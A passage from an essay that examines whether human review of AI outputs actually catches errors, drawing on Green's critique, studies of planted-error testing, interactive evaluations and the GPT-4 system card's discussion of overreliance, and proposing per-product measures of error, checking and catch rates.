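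The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a system makes 100 errors per 1,000 decisions, and an authority will accept at most 30. The vendor promises that staff will check every output and catch 80% of the errors, which would leave 20, so the authority approves the system. If staff check only half of the outputs and catch 40% of the errors in those, 80 errors get through. Without the promise of review, the authority would have rejected the system.

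Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If a faulty reply includes a default line saying the doctor reviewed it, the doctor will look responsible, even if the software's design encouraged a quick glance.

Green's point applies only partly to consumer products. He wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't refuse, whereas a search user can ignore the summary. But a company uses oversight in a similar way when it answers criticism of a false overview by pointing to its warning that readers should check. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert, Walter, who complains that many people see human oversight "as a panacea."

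Human review is still worth keeping where it works. The AI's false marks didn't seem to mislead the most experienced readers of brain scans, and radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support. Even the doctors in the simulated inbox caught a third of the errors, whereas sending the drafts automatically would have let every error reach patients.

Whether weak review is better than none therefore depends on what would happen without it. If a hospital would use the AI anyway, a doctor who catches a third of its errors makes patients safer. If the hospital adopts the AI only because it believes doctors will catch nearly all of its errors, patients may be worse off than if doctors wrote the replies themselves. Green's remedy fits both cases. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both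 to public review before adopting the algorithm.

### Testing products with the people who use them

Getting that evidence requires tests on people as well as on the AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff completed training. An experiment could measure how many planted errors the staff catch. The checklist is far cheaper, but a hospital could pass it even if its doctors missed two thirds of the errors.

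Developers have mostly tested models in isolation. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), a paper led by Ibrahim, notes that this is changing but describes three problems with the usual methods. They test answers to separate prompts, so they miss effects that build up as people use a system. They assume everyone experiences a system the same way. And they may not measure the harm they are meant to.

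All three problems affect the answer about blood tests. A test of the model can show that "every two weeks" is wrong, but not that a reader who has seen 20 correct summaries will stop checking. The result would also be the same whether the reader is a nurse who spots the mistake immediately or a patient who doesn't. And if the developer asked people how much they trusted the answer, the developer would still not know how many would follow it.

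Ibrahim's paper is mainly about sustained interaction with AI systems that people treat as social partners, so its approach suits a chatbot someone uses every evening better than a summary someone reads for five seconds. An evaluation built for long conversations could fail to cover embedded products, as tests of single prompts do.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) applies more directly to search. It argues that developers have to test the whole application with people, not just the model, to find out how useful an AI search engine is to its users. The same should be true of how often it misleads them. A model that does well in a chat test may mislead more people once a company shortens its answers, moves the sources and puts a trusted brand above the text.

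This limits what can be learned from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results at release. One model can run a chat app, a search summary and a hospital inbox. Its score on factual questions helps to estimate the error rate in the formula, but doesn't measure how often users will check its output in each product or how many errors they will catch. In its system card for GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI treated overreliance as a risk and wrote that reducing it depends especially on the developers who build products with the model. Those developers may know far more about the interface than about the model's mistakes, while OpenAI is in the opposite position.

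Companies collect data from real products, such as approval rates for coding agents and clicks from search pages, but these figures don't show how many errors users caught.

A better report would give three numbers for each product: how often the AI is wrong, how often people check it, and how many errors they catch when they do. A search company couldn't ethically plant false medical advice in live results, but it could recruit volunteers to use a copy of the real page, give them a task other than judging the summary, and correct any planted errors before they leave. For live products, it could look for real errors afterward and count how many users had opened a page that contradicted them. Volunteers may be unusually careful, and opening a page doesn't prove that someone read it. Still, if the company ran the first test on both its search summaries and its chat app, it could see whether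 the same notice telling people to check works equally well in both.
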